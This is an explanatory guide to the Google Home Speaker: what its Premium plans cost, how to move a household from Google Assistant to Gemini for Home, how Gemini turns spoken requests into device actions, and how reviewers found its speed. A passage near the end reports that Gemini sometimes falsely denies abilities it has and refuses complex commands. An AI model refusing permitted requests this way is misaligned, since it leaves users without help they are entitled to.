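It seldom makes sense to buy an AI plan just for the speaker. AI Pro started at $20 a month in June 2026 (Schenck, 2026, *Google's most affordable AI plan just got much more tempting*), twice the price of Standard. AI Ultra cost $99 in November (Tom's Guide, *Google just gave its $99 AI Ultra plan a free upgrade*). One exception was a Black Friday offer of AI Pro for $100 a year to existing subscribers to Google's AI plans, described on November 23 in *Google Gemini AI Pro for just $100 a year* (Lynch, 2026). That is the same price as a year of Standard, which AI Pro includes.

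### What the speaker costs over one and three years

These totals are for one speaker at its full US price, before tax and without a trial.

| | First year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| No subscription | $99.99 | $99.99 |
| Standard, paid yearly | $199.99 | $399.99 |
| Standard, paid monthly | $219.99 | $459.99 |
| Advanced, paid yearly | $299.99 | $699.99 |
| Advanced, paid monthly | $339.99 | $819.99 |

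For a new buyer who gets a 30-day trial and then pays $10 a month for Standard, the first year costs $209.99, including the speaker. Paying for a full year when the trial ends lowers that to $199.99, and the subscription then lasts a month into the second year. Buyers who got the six-month trial, which is no longer available to new buyers, pay $159.99 in the first year if they then subscribe monthly.

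Billed yearly for three years, Standard costs three times as much as the speaker and Advanced costs six times as much, so the decision to subscribe affects the total cost far more than saving $20 on the speaker.

Yearly billing costs the same as ten monthly payments, so it saves money only for people who keep the plan for more than ten months. Google generally gives no refund for the unused part of a billing period. To change from monthly to yearly billing, a subscriber has to turn off automatic renewal, wait for the current period to end and subscribe again. Paying monthly at first is safer for anyone who isn't sure they'll use the extra features.

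For an AI Pro subscriber, Standard adds nothing to the price of the speaker, and three years of Advanced add $360 rather than $600.

These totals exclude cameras, which a household needs to get much out of Advanced. Google has also raised its camera prices, according to Android Central's *Google raises prices on the TV Streamer and Nest cameras effective today*.

### The argument over the paywall

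Reviewers have objected mainly to the charge for Gemini Live. Stuff's *Google’s new Home Speaker is fine* (2026) gave the speaker four stars out of five but called the charge a letdown, because the reviewer could have nearly the same conversations for free on his Android phone. Gemini Live had helped him plan a weekend around his baby son's naps, the hot weather and a Formula One race, but he had used it only a few times outside testing and saw no reason to pay for it on a second device.

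Thurrott's reviewer made the same comparison with the phone and called the product a speaker for the "enshittification era", a term for companies making their services worse for customers to earn more from them. He had expected little from a "ball of plastic and fabric", but soon got caught up in a Gemini Live conversation about a book he was writing. He objected to Google putting Gemini Live, which he thought was perhaps the speaker's most important feature, behind the paywall.

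The Next Web argued that the subscription is the real product. In its view, the $99.99 speaker is a way to get Gemini into the house, and Google is betting that people will keep paying once the trial runs out. In *The new Google Home Speaker wants to be your friend*, Bray (2026) also told British readers that they would have to pay to make the most of the speaker.

Google's answer, according to Kattukaran, is that the main assistant costs nothing extra and Premium is for more advanced features. The launch post partly supports him. The Next Web wrote that the features Google had promoted didn't come with the speaker, but Chen and Alexander gave more space to flexible commands, which every household gets for free.

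Engadget's reviewer was also disappointed, but not surprised, because Nest Aware had two tiers that divided the features in much the same way. That precedent best justifies charging for video, since camera owners were already paying Google to store recordings and Premium continues that arrangement under a new name. It is a weaker justification for charging for conversation because, as Kattukaran wrote, Nest Aware was focused on cameras. The reviewer's complaint was about Gemini Live and creating routines by voice, not video storage.

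Running costs may explain part of the charge, since a long conversation takes more computing than a request to turn off a lamp. But Google also pays for that computing when people use Gemini Live on their phones, where it is free, so cost alone can't explain why Google charges for it on the speaker. Google hasn't published figures that would show whether $10 a month is reasonable.

How much people lose without a subscription depends on the kind of conversation they want. The free Continued Conversation setting lets them ask follow-up questions without repeating "Hey Google". Stuff's reviewer used it to ask about a Formula One race and then get more detail about the circuit and the favourites, so his claim that the assistant "won't do conversations" without a subscription is too strong. Gemini Live is most useful on a speaker for longer discussions when someone's hands are busy or their phone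 is in another room.

### Who gains from each plan

The free assistant is enough for most people who have no Nest cameras. They can use Gemini Live on a phone for longer conversations. A new owner can start with the free version and save the trial until they have a particular feature to try. After a few weeks, it will be clearer whether anyone in the house misses the paid features.

Standard makes most sense for a household with a video doorbell or a camera or two that sometimes needs to see what happened yesterday or last week. Engadget's reviewer thought it would suit most people who weren't heavily invested in video security. A home without Nest cameras can still use the smoke-alarm alerts and the help with automations, though Stuff's reviewer thought every paid feature except Gemini Live would be wasted there. In the US, someone who is often away might pay $100 a year for the smoke-alarm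 alerts alone. Someone who enjoys talking to Gemini while cooking might pay the same for Gemini Live, preferably if they still enjoy it after a month's trial.

Advanced is for people who regularly search recordings from several cameras, or who need continuous footage because a missed event would matter. It costs $100 a year more than Standard. A family that only wants to know who rang the bell can scroll through Standard's 30 days of clips. AI Pro subscribers already have Standard and can add Advanced for a month for $10 to see whether they use the searches and summaries.

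## Moving a household from Google Assistant to Gemini

When someone accepts the Gemini for Home upgrade in the Google Home app, every compatible speaker and display in the home switches from Google Assistant, and everyone who lives there gets the new assistant immediately. Devices the household adds later also switch, as does any incompatible device that becomes compatible. Nobody can reverse the upgrade, even on a single speaker. Owners who stay with Google can choose only when to switch, because Google Assistant ends in less than eight months.

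### The August 2027 deadline

Google announced the August 2, 2027 retirement date in "A modern foundation for your smart home", a November 20, 2026 post on its Home and Nest forum. The company promised that Gemini would be available across all devices, though Schenck expected to hear of problems on some older ones.

According to the summary of Google's post in *Google Is Shutting Down the Nest App and Assistant on Speakers* (Faisal, 2026), Google wants to concentrate its engineering and security work on one app and one assistant. The company says that every device it supports today will keep working, that Gemini for Home will reach more countries in the coming months, and that it will publish more details before the deadline.

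In the same post, Google sets an earlier deadline for owners of older Nest cameras and thermostats than the August one for speakers. The Nest app, which Google kept running alongside the Google Home app, stops working on January 25, 2027. Schedules and settings will move to the Google Home app automatically, but custom video clips saved in the Nest app won't, so owners need to download them first. From March 25, Google plans to delete Nest accounts that owners haven't moved to a Google Account, along with their data.

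TechRadar's *Google reveals final shutdown date for Google Assistant* reported a separate deadline of September 4, 2026, for Android phones and watches, so someone who already talks to Gemini on a phone may still have Google Assistant on every speaker in the house.

### Who can switch

In August 2026 Google listed 20 countries for early access: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and 14 in Europe. Finland was included, but Finnish wasn't one of the ten listed languages, so a Finnish household would have to speak to its assistant in another language. Users also had to be in a listed country, so a Spanish speaker in Argentina had to wait for Google to add it.

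Most households in those countries no longer need an invitation. Google (2026) opened early access on May 27 to all existing users in the 19 countries it then covered, though in May a home with a Google Workspace account or a Family Link child account could not opt in. Google began sending invitations in Germany on June 2.

Google sells Workspace accounts to businesses and other organisations, but some families use them to have email addresses at their own domain. 9to5Google reported that in April Google let Workspace users share a home and set up newer devices but still kept them out of Gemini for Home. Google's help page still excluded them in August. The May notice referred to any home that "has one of these accounts", so one housemate who joined with a work address may be enough to block everyone. That person could try joining with a personal Gmail account instead.

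It is less clear whether children can use Gemini for Home if their accounts are supervised through Family Link, Google's service for parents. Earlier in 2026, Thurrott's *Google Gemini for Home Adds Spanish Support and Launches in Mexico* reported that it was available to children with supervised accounts, and quoted Kattukaran recommending it for spelling homework. The May notice contradicts that report. By August, the help page described how the assistant treats children whose voices it recognises, and the page's advice for people who couldn't get the upgrade mentioned only Workspace accounts.

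Google may have lifted the restriction over the summer, or the May notice may have been wrong. Google says it writes its release notes with Gemini's help and warns that they may need correcting. The August page makes it more likely than not that a child's account no longer blocks the switch, but parents can check by looking for the upgrade banner in the app. If the banner is missing, they don't need to remove the child's account from the home to get the upgrade, since Google Assistant still works.

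Software versions are less likely to cause trouble. The Google Home app must be version 4.1 or later, and it had reached 4.18 by June 2026. Speakers need version 3.76 of their Cast firmware (the software built into the device), and Google's displays need version 28 of their Fuchsia firmware.

### Making a list before the switch

Since a household can't switch back to Google Assistant, the most useful preparation is to record what works now. The record should list every speaker and display with its manufacturer, every device people control by voice, and the services the assistant uses. Google groups those services in the app as calendar, communication, home control, media, notes and lists, photos, and tasks, which can serve as a checklist.

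Automations need more care than lamps, especially those started by a spoken phrase. When Gemini for Home launched in 2025, Google told customers that it supported all the same actions as Google Assistant but might respond differently. Some Android Authority readers disagreed in comments that Walker (2026) collected in *Poll* after the retirement announcement. One had begun using automations in place of voice commands that had once worked. Another wrote that Gemini couldn't run a good-morning routine and often needed a second request to set a reminder.

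Google had said in April that it had changed how Gemini handles routines so that other smart home commands wouldn't interfere with them. The readers didn't say when they last tried their routines, so their comments don't prove that the April changes failed. But the comments are a good reason to write down each routine's exact starting phrase and all its actions, in case someone has to rebuild it.

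It also helps to test every device on the list just before the switch. Many smart plugs and bulbs connect to Google through an account with their manufacturer. That link can expire, and the device then appears offline whichever assistant the home uses. Since April, the Google Home app has prompted owners to relink the account from the device's own page. Repairing these links first keeps owners from blaming Gemini for an existing fault.

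### Accepting the upgrade

On an Android phone, Google recommends updating Speech Recognition and Synthesis, a Google component that handles spoken language, before starting. The rest takes place in the Google Home app:

1. Tap the profile picture or initial at the top right, then Home settings.
2. Find the banner that begins "Set up Gemini for Home" and tap Get started.
3. Read and acknowledge the disclosures.
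4. Choose a voice, which will apply to every speaker in the home, and a filter for sensitive answers.

People can also start the switch from a computer, on Google's home website. Anyone who manages speakers in a second place, such as a parent's house, should check that the app is showing the right home before tapping Get started. Setup may also include an offer of a paid trial, as it did for Mouse Print's writer.

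If the banner is missing even though the country and accounts are eligible, the household may still need to request early access, also under Home settings. That request can fail if the user doesn't allow other people to add them to groups in Google Groups, Google's service for mailing lists and forums.

People who aren't ready to switch can choose "Not now" when the notification arrives. According to Google, subscribers to Google Home Premium will find the offer again when they open the app or check its inbox. Owners can put off the switch this way for months.

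Google suggests checking that the switch has worked by asking the assistant what it is. According to the help page, Gemini should reply that it is a "language learning model", which presumably means a large language model. The app is a more reliable check because its home settings will show either "Google Assistant" or "Gemini for Home voice assistant". Google Assistant's voices are also named after colours, such as Red, while Gemini's are named after plants, such as Pothos.

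The app shows which assistant the home uses, but a speaker from another company may not have switched with the rest. It's worth asking each of those speakers which assistant it uses, then testing every device and routine.

### Smart plugs, other companies' speakers and Sonos

Grush, who writes for Android Authority, switched a home with several older devices from Google and other companies to Gemini. Most of his smart home equipment carried over, including some of his most generic devices, but one cheap, unbranded smart plug stopped working. He doesn't give a cause, so it isn't clear whether relinking or resetting a similar plug would help.

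Grush had more trouble with his displays from other companies. Such devices are supposed to get most of Gemini for Home, but as of December 3, 2026, neither his JBL Link View nor his Lenovo Smart Display had received it. Some owners of Lenovo and Insignia devices had received the upgrade, including people with the same Lenovo display. Even after Google begins upgrading a model, then, some households that own it may not get the upgrade soon.

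The JBL display kept running Google Assistant, but with limited support. It could still control his smart home and do other basic things, but he heard "I'm sorry, I didn't understand" more often when he searched for information or used other Assistant functions. Under Google's rules, the display should switch to Gemini automatically once it becomes compatible. Until then, a household like his has two assistants, and people have to remember which one they are talking to.

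Grush's strongest warning is for owners of Sonos speakers. Google managed the Assistant software on many of its partners' devices, so it can upgrade them more easily. Sonos, however, built its own features and commands around Google Assistant, and he says these can stop working completely when the household switches to Gemini. He expects Gemini to reach Sonos speakers eventually but advises owners to wait for official support.

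For people who have only Google's own speakers and displays, he recommends switching now. He had problems at first but found the experience much better after the late November updates, even on the original Google Home. *Google Home and Gemini Get 19+ Changes in Fresh Update* (Kellen, 2026) lists several of those changes. Google fixed a fault that made Gemini lose track of requests such as "turn them back on", and another that made it reply "nothing is playing" when someone asked it to stop the music. On Android phones, the app's controls for stereo pairs and speaker groups also became more reliable.

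This account covers one man's experience in one home, and he is more used to troubleshooting than most people. It is still more useful than a general verdict on Gemini because he names the devices that failed and describes what each could still do.

### What other users report

Reactions to the switch have mostly been complaints, but that may be changing. *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) describes a Nest Mini owner on Reddit who had resisted the upgrade and gave in only to stop the notifications. The owner expected it to be horrible but was impressed by how quickly it turned lights on and off. People with low expectations may be easily pleased, though, and a forum thread can't show how common this experience is.

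Walker's article included a reader poll on whether Gemini for Home had improved. Of 64 votes, 48% were for "Yes, it's gotten better" and 27% for "No, it's as bad as ever". People who had always been happy with it cast 5%, and people who hadn't switched cast 20%. Roughly three in five of those who had switched had noticed an improvement. The voters chose to take part and had probably come to the page because they had strong feelings about the subject. Gemini could also have improved a great deal and still be worse than Google Assistant, a comparison the poll didn't cover.

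A second poll, in Grush's article, asked about people's plans and had only 29 votes. More voters planned to move to another company's system (28%) than to stay with Google and switch to Gemini (21%), a difference of two votes. The largest group (34%) didn't use Google smart home devices. The poll isn't useful for estimating how many households will leave.

### One household's decision

Suppose a family in Ohio is considering the switch in December 2026. They have a Nest Audio, two Nest Minis, a JBL Link View in the kitchen, and a Sonos speaker in the bedroom that they control by voice every night. They also have eight smart lamps, an unbranded plug for the coffee maker, and a good-morning routine. Their nine-year-old has a Family Link account.

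| What they have | What could happen if they switch now | How much it matters to them |
|---|---|---|
| Nest Audio and Nest Minis | All three run Gemini for Home | A gain, mainly for longer or more complicated requests |
| JBL Link View | It may stay on a limited Google Assistant | It should still control the lights, but recipe searches may fail more often |
| Sonos speaker | Its voice commands may stop working | They would notice the first night |
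| Lamps and plug | Most should carry over | They can replace the plug if it fails |
| Good-morning routine | They may have to rebuild it | A nuisance, but a small one if they have written it down |
| Child's account | It may prevent them from opting in | They can find out by looking for the banner |

This family should wait because of the Sonos speaker. Switching would probably take away something they use every day, and they couldn't switch back to recover it. They lose little by waiting, since their current assistant works until August and Google is still fixing the new one. They could look again at the start of April, four months before the deadline. If Gemini is available on Sonos speakers by then, they can switch and put up with the kitchen display until its upgrade arrives.

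They could also switch sooner by moving one of the Nest Minis into the bedroom for voice commands and using a phone to play music on the Sonos speaker. That makes sense if they badly want a Gemini feature such as handling several commands in one sentence.

A Google Home Speaker as a Christmas gift would complicate the plan, because accepting Gemini for the new speaker means accepting it for the whole house. The family would do better to decide what to do about the bedroom before anyone starts the setup.

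If the same family had no Sonos or JBL devices, they could switch in December. A plug might stop working, and they might spend a morning rebuilding a routine, but they would face both problems by August even if they waited.

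## How Gemini turns a spoken request into an action

When someone says "Hey Google, turn off all the lights except my bedside lamp" to a Google Home Speaker, several pieces of software process the request, some on the speaker and others on remote servers. Google describes parts of this process in its help pages and release notes but leaves gaps, particularly about where each step runs.

| Step | In the bedside-lamp request | Where it runs | Basis |
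|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the wake phrase | Software picks out "Hey Google" | The speaker | Inferred |
| Finding the end of the request | The microphone stays open until "lamp" | Unknown | Google describes the step but not its location |
| Recognising the speech | Sound becomes words | Probably Google's servers | Inferred |
| Interpreting the request | A language model identifies an action, a group of devices and an exception | Google's servers | Inferred from the speaker's small memory |
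| Matching the devices | The assistant draws up a list of lamps to turn off | Probably Google's servers | Google mentions "backend processing" of device commands |
| Sending the commands | Each lamp on the list receives an "off" command | The home network for some lamps, the manufacturer's servers for others | Google documents both routes |

*SCENIC* (2026), a research paper on smart home commands, describes the same division of work in recent assistants that use language models, where a large model in the cloud does the reasoning and devices in the home mostly sense, communicate and relay commands.

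### From "Hey Google" to a list of lamps

The speaker almost certainly detects the wake phrase on the device, because otherwise it would have to send every sound in the room to Google. It can miss a real request or react to something that only sounds like one. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* that Google had reduced accidental activations just before the speaker went on sale. Owners can also adjust the "Hey Google" sensitivity in the app.

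The software then has to judge when the user has finished. Because "turn off all the lights" is already a complete command, the assistant could act on it if the user pauses before "except", and turn off the lamp too. In March 2026, Google tried to stop the assistant from cutting people off, and in April it changed this step to account for how fast a person talks.

Older assistants convert speech to text and then interpret the text. Some newer AI models can process sound directly, and Google hasn't said which method Gemini for Home uses. With either method, if the assistant mistakes "bedside lamp" for "bedroom lamp", it can turn on the wrong light even if every later step works correctly.

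Next, the language model has to identify the action (turn off), the group (all the lights) and the exception (my bedside lamp). Since March, "turn off the lights" should affect only the room the user is in, according to Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements*. "Turn off all the lights" should cover the whole home, but not a second home on the same account. But when Gizmodo's reviewer said "all the lights", Gemini took it to mean those in his bedroom.

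The assistant finds the lights using the names and rooms that the household entered in the app, along with data from each device's manufacturer. In Google's example, a device called "Table Glow" counts as a lamp because the manufacturer's data identify it as one, even though its name doesn't contain "lamp" or "light". When an ordinary lamp is plugged into a smart plug, the manufacturer's data describe only the plug, so a request for "all the lights" may miss the lamp unless its name shows that it is a light.

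The exception has to match a device too. If two people each have a bedside lamp, "my" identifies the right one only if the assistant knows who is talking and which lamp is theirs. Google's Voice Match recognizes voices, but Google doesn't say that it links people to their lamps. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* that since November, Gemini can ask which device the user meant when several fit, instead of guessing.

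### From the list to the lamps

Once the assistant has a list of lamps, its commands may reach them by different routes. Many devices receive commands through their manufacturer's servers, using the account that the owner linked to Google. Others can receive them over the home network. *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop* (Oberoi, 2026) describes an October update that let people with a Hue bridge (the box that connects Hue bulbs to the network) control their Philips Hue lights locally through a Google Home hub. Google said other Matter devices with a compatible hub should also respond faster, and compared the result to flipping a physical switch.

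Local control shortens only the last part of the process. The language model still needs Google's servers, so a household with Matter lamps shouldn't expect the bedside-lamp request to work when its internet connection is down.

Because each lamp has its own connection, a request can work for one lamp and fail for another. Google says that hidden connection errors often cause slow responses and "offline" messages, and in April it gave device makers a web page for monitoring these errors. If one lamp stays on, the quickest check is to tap it in the Google Home app. If the lamp doesn't respond to the tap, it probably has a connection problem, and rephrasing the request won't help. If the tap works, the assistant may have omitted the lamp from its list.

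### Longer requests, corrections and follow-ups

Gemini has to split a sentence with several commands before it can act on them. In one of Google's examples, a user who is cooking chicken asks for a 20-minute timer, and in the same sentence tells Gemini to run the vacuum cleaner and put on relaxing music.

When one spoken request asks for a timer named "chicken", a vacuum action and music, Gemini has to turn it into three actions. It sets the named timer and passes the other two actions to the vacuum's controls and a music service. Any one of these can fail even if the others work. Until October, for instance, asking for "relaxing music" could produce rain or white noise instead.

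Google advertised requests that combine several commands when it launched the speaker, but the feature was still incomplete. On September 2, Oberoi (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* that users could now combine media commands with other types in one request. Google had already promised in its May release notes that a single command could handle blinds, lights, a timer and a podcast. Most likely, some combinations worked in the summer and others didn't.

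Corrections work because the model can use the whole sentence before it acts. In Chen and Alexander's coffee-maker example, "I meant turn it on!" replaces the original action, and "it" refers to the coffee maker. The pause before the correction is risky because if the software treats the request as finished after "coffee maker", it will turn the machine off. The correction then becomes a separate request that may need its own "Hey Google".

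Some requests require a fact that the user hasn't supplied. If someone wants a reminder to book brunch a month before Mother's Day, the assistant must find the date, count back a month and create the reminder. Mother's Day falls in March in Britain and in May in the United States, so an assistant that used the wrong country's date would set the reminder for the wrong day. Listening to the confirmation is worthwhile, especially for alarms, because Google fixed a fault in May that mixed up AM and PM.

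The assistant interprets follow-ups using what it retains from earlier requests. After asking how much time is left on a timer, a user can wait a few minutes and say "how about now?" The technology site Droid Life reported that Google had extended this memory to 15 minutes across Gemini for Home. Diaz (2026), in *Gemini's memory isn't looking so bad now*, dated the update to late July. An optional setting, Conversation across devices, lets people continue an exchange on a speaker in another room.

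More memory also makes a new kind of error possible, because the assistant has to decide whether a request continues the previous exchange. "How about in Seattle?" makes sense only after a question about the weather, but "turn off the fan" is a new command. Google said in April that it had improved the assistant's ability to tell the two apart.

### Ordinary requests, Continued Conversation and Gemini Live

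People can talk to the speaker in three ways, which differ mainly in how long the microphone stays open.

| | Ordinary request | Continued Conversation | Gemini Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to start | "Hey Google", then the request | The same, after turning on the setting in the app | "Hey Google, let's chat" |
| Follow-ups | Need "Hey Google", unless Gemini has asked a question | Need no wake phrase for a few seconds after each answer | Need no wake phrase until the chat ends |
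| Device control | Yes | Yes | Reaching subscribers gradually since late November 2026 |
| Cost | Free | Free | Paid |

The microphone reopens by itself when Gemini needs more information, even in an ordinary exchange, according to 9to5Google's *This is Gemini for Home and the redesigned Home app*. A user who asks for a recipe's ingredients can therefore answer a question about portions without repeating the wake phrase.

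Continued Conversation keeps the microphone open after other answers too, and the speaker's lights pulse while it listens. Google released the current version on April 21, 2026, in every language the assistant supports. Once someone turns the feature on, it works for everyone in the home, including guests.

The difficulty is telling a follow-up from household talk. If a parent asks how many grams are in an ounce, then tells a child to "turn that off", the assistant has to work out that the second remark wasn't meant for it. Google has adjusted this several times. *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* (Schenck, 2026) reports that in late October Google also fixed a fault that made speakers announce they hadn't understood when nobody had said anything. Households where several people talk at once may prefer to leave the setting off.

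Saying "stop" or "no thanks" closes the microphone. People also say "stop" to silence alarms, timers and music, so until an October fix, Gemini sometimes ended the conversation and left an alarm ringing.

Engadget's reviewer used Gemini Live to ask about that day's World Cup matches, then the next day's, the teams' earlier results and the weather forecast for the matches. Gemini followed the conversation throughout. Live can also interpret between 30 languages.

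For most of 2026, though, Live was poorly suited to running a home because users had to end the chat to control a device. On November 18, mobiFlip's *Google kündigt schnelleres Gemini Live für Smart Home an* (2026) reported that Google had promised a faster architecture for Live that would let users control devices and set timers as they talked. Google had said only that it would arrive "soon", which the German site thought could mean 2027. A week later, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Google had begun releasing the update, which also covered reminders, and that it would continue to reach subscribers over the coming weeks. In early December, some subscribers may still be waiting for it.

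### Automations from a description or a camera

An automation has a starter, such as sunset, and one or more actions. It may also have conditions, such as nobody being home. When a user asks Gemini to light the porch and lock the front door at sunset each day, the language model converts the request into those parts and the app stores them as a rule. The rule can then run each evening without the model interpreting the request again, which should make it more predictable than repeating the command every night.

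Any mistake in the conversion will repeat every night too, so it's important to check a new automation's time, devices and actions in the app. The app also previews automations that are about to run.

Gemini can't build every automation a user describes. Between January and March 2026, Google added many starters to the app's automation editor that the description tools did not yet support, including humidity levels, water leaks and presses of a physical button. If Gemini can't create a rule, the user may still be able to create it in the editor. Keverenge reported another method in November, when Google began letting outside AI agents create and change automations. That feature is in early access and will mainly interest people who already use such an agent.

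Since May 27, a camera can also start an automation when it records an event that the user has described. The user writes a phrase such as "Raccoon near trash bin", chooses which cameras to use, and adds an action, such as turning on the garden lights. Gemini then checks whether the picture fits the description. It can therefore be much more selective than a traditional motion sensor, which would also react to a cat or a visitor, but it can make mistakes that a simple sensor can't.

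Google advises describing only things the camera can see clearly, and using "person" or "someone" instead of a more specific term. To have the automation react to a particular person, the owner needs to turn on Familiar Faces and use that person's name. "Car door left open" is a reasonable trigger if the camera has a good view of the car, but "Visitor looks lost" would be a poor one because the camera can't show whether someone is lost. Lighting is a sensible place to start because a garden light turned on by mistake does little harm.

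### Which Gemini model the speaker uses

On May 5, 2026, Google announced that it had moved Gemini for Home to Gemini 3.1. It said the new model was better at requests with several steps, such as adding the ingredients for paella to one list while checking spices off another, and less likely to create a duplicate list when one with a similar name already existed.

Gemini 3.1 is the latest version that Google is known to have confirmed for the assistant, although the company may have changed the model since. Google mentioned further model updates later in May and in June but gave no version numbers. Neither Android Authority's reports on the autumn updates nor mobiFlip's report on Gemini Live names a newer model.

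The assistant may use different models for different tasks. In March, Google said it had moved "answers" to more recent Gemini models, referring specifically to questions seeking information. An update that improves answers about history may therefore not improve how the assistant controls the lights.

### Why it understands the sentence and still gets it wrong

The model learned how people use "except" from its training text, but that text doesn't describe a particular family's lamps, so the assistant has to give the model each device's name, room and type. If two lamps have similar names or one is listed in the wrong room, the model can interpret the English correctly and still choose the wrong lamp.

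Indirect requests depend even more on this information. In an example from Kattukaran, someone upstairs says they are about to cook and asks for the lights by the stove. Gemini has to infer that the stove is in the kitchen and override the usual assumption that a request concerns the room where it was made. This works only if the app has a light in a room called "Kitchen" or something similar.

Language models can also give different responses to the same words. This is useful when someone asks for a bedtime story, but a problem when they ask to turn on a light. According to 9to5Google, Google spent a lot of time on this problem when it rebuilt its smart home system for Gemini, but it hasn't explained its solution in detail.

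Gemini can lose context for a related reason. The model can understand "turn them back on" only if the software gives it the earlier exchange and it connects "them" with the right devices. The late-November fix for forgotten lights shows that Gemini could lose track of devices shortly after the original command, well within its 15-minute memory.

Gemini sometimes denies an ability it has. In May, Google said it had reduced how often the assistant wrongly claimed it couldn't play music or control lights. In November it promised fewer refusals of complex commands. These false denials probably happen because the model generates "I can't do that" the same way it generates any other sentence, without necessarily checking the list of actions available to it. A denial is therefore weak evidence about what the speaker can do, and it's worth trying the request again in simpler words. Other refusals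 come from the household's settings. Google recommends checking the parental controls and the response filter if the assistant won't answer an appropriate question.

*HomeBench* (2025) tested 13 language models on some of these problems, using a collection of more than 170,000 commands for 100 simulated homes. Some commands involved one device and others several. The collection also included invalid commands, which a home can't carry out, and commands that combined valid and invalid parts.

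The bedside-lamp request shows why tests need invalid commands as well as valid ones. The request is good English even in a home with no device called "bedside lamp". In that home, a careful assistant would say that it couldn't find the lamp or ask which one the user meant, but a careless one would turn off every light, including the one the user wanted to keep on.

*HomeBench* also tried to improve the models by giving them examples, retrieving relevant information and training them further. Its commands were all in English and it did not account for differences between brands, so it represents a simpler home than most people have. *SCENIC* notes that *HomeBench* and similar collections give little coverage to indirect commands, and argues that difficulty depends on how people express what they want as well as on the number of devices.

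A model that does well in tests can still make enough mistakes for a household to notice. MiCU, the small model that Han and colleagues trained for Xiaomi Home, chose the wrong action for 5% of test commands. At that rate, a family that gives 20 commands a day would see about one mistake daily, though Gemini for Home may have a different error rate.

### Naming devices and phrasing requests

Owners can give Gemini clearer information, first by assigning every device to the right room in the Google Home app. Since March, Gemini has excluded devices with no assigned room from general requests about a room, so an unassigned lamp in the bedroom may stay on when someone asks Gemini to turn off the bedroom lights.

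Each device needs a name that people in the house will say, such as "Bedside lamp" rather than a model number. If there are two, "Anna's bedside lamp" and "Ben's bedside lamp" are easier to tell apart than "Bedside lamp 1" and "Bedside lamp 2", and it is better for everyone to use these names than to say "my". For a lamp on a smart plug, including "lamp" in the name hints to the assistant that the plug controls a lamp, which the manufacturer's data don't indicate.

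Asking "what lights are on?" in Ask Home, the app's text chat, is a good way to test the names in advance. If a lit lamp is missing from the answer, a command for "all the lights" will probably miss it too.

Automations that start with a spoken phrase also need distinctive names. Gemini could interpret "Party time" as a request for music, while "start the Friday lights" is harder to misinterpret. Names such as "Rice" and "Chicken" help distinguish timers when more than one is running.

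It helps to state the area first and avoid a long pause before an exception. "Turn off every light in the house except Anna's bedside lamp" leaves less to infer than the original sentence. After a break in the conversation, repeating the device's name is safer than saying "it" or "them". Combining several commands in one sentence is convenient when a mistake would be harmless, but it is better to set a morning alarm in a separate request and wait to hear the time repeated.

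## Testing speed and reliability

Latency is the time between the end of a spoken request and the response or action. Reliability is how often the assistant does the right thing. An assistant can do well on one and badly on the other, for example if it responds quickly but often turns on the wrong light. Most of the published evidence comes from reviewers who used the speaker at home and estimated the delays, and nearly all of it predates Google's November 2026 updates.

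### Complaints and speed claims before the launch

The first complaints came from people running Gemini for Home on speakers they already owned. In November 2025, two weeks into early access, Google answered frequent questions from these users. One was why the assistant didn't fully understand requests, such as one for a 5 pm alarm that it set wrongly, according to Briefly's *Google says its confusing Gemini Home rollout is going just great*. In May 2026, Google announced a fix for mixing up AM and PM.

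On March 17, 2026, Google said the assistant had become 40% faster at everyday commands such as "turn on the lights". Gizmodo's *Using Gemini to Turn on Your Lights Is Now 40% Faster* tested this on an old Nest Mini with about six light commands. Most were quick, but the bedroom lights once took four seconds, about as long as before the update. The writer thought 40% felt roughly right. Six tries are too few to judge reliability, because one slow response in six is consistent with a true rate of slow responses anywhere from under 1% to over 60%.

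Android Authority's *I just got Gemini on my Google Home and Nest speakers* gave a harsher account that spring, from a home in France with two Nest Audios, a second-generation Nest Hub and a Pixel Tablet. Asking about the weather took longer than finding a phone and opening its weather app. The nearest speaker answered only two or three of the writer's 10 to 15 daily commands, and sometimes all the speakers listened but none replied.

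The home had solid Wi-Fi and an internet connection averaging over 500 megabits per second, so a slow connection is an unlikely explanation. The same speakers had already been malfunctioning for months under Google Assistant, so Gemini can't be the only cause. The writer found that switching to Gemini made the problems worse, and disliked how much its answers varied. When asked for Real Madrid's last result, Gemini just gave the score, but for Barcelona's it described the match first. It did handle some requests better than Google Assistant, such as recognizing that avocado was already on the shopping list.

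On April 28, Google announced a further speed gain of "up to 1.5 seconds" for lights and plugs in English, French and Spanish. It also promised "near-instant execution" of basic timer commands. On May 11, it announced more speed improvements for lights, timers and alarms.

Google didn't publish the original response times, so neither the 40% nor the 1.5-second figure shows how long a command takes now. A five-second wait would drop to three seconds if "40% faster" means 40% less delay, but only to about 3.6 seconds if it means 40% more speed. A saving of 1.5 seconds would turn 2.5 seconds into one, or ten into 8.5, and "up to" means that many commands may have gained less. Google also didn't say whether it timed commands until the assistant replied or until the lamp came on, which can depend on another company's servers.

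### What reviewers found from June to August

Three reviewers of the Google Home Speaker reported delays in seconds. The table also includes Gizmodo's March test on the older Nest Mini. Tuohy's figures come from her review for The Verge.

| Test | Speaker and length of use | Lights | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo, March 2026 | Nest Mini, about six light commands | Mostly quick, once 4 seconds | Weather: 2 to 3 seconds |
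| Tuohy, around the June launch | Google Home Speaker, five days | Sometimes close to 10 seconds | Three actions in one sentence: 10 seconds |
| Android Central, July 4 | Google Home Speaker, about a week | About 1 second | Timers: often 20 to 25 seconds; shopping list: 5 to 10 seconds |
| BGR, August 18 | Google Home Speaker, a couple of weeks | 5 to 10 seconds | No figures |

The earliest reviews were fairly positive. On June 24, 9to5Google's reviewer found the speaker faster than his Nest Hub or Nest Mini, and said things started "almost instantly". Engadget's reviewer, writing the same day, had used it for less than a week. In his home, it controlled several other speakers, a robot vacuum cleaner and an Android television, though he had to correct the automation he began by voice. His result is encouraging for homes with a few devices, but he said his home wasn't the smartest and that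 he couldn't predict how the speaker would perform in a complicated one.

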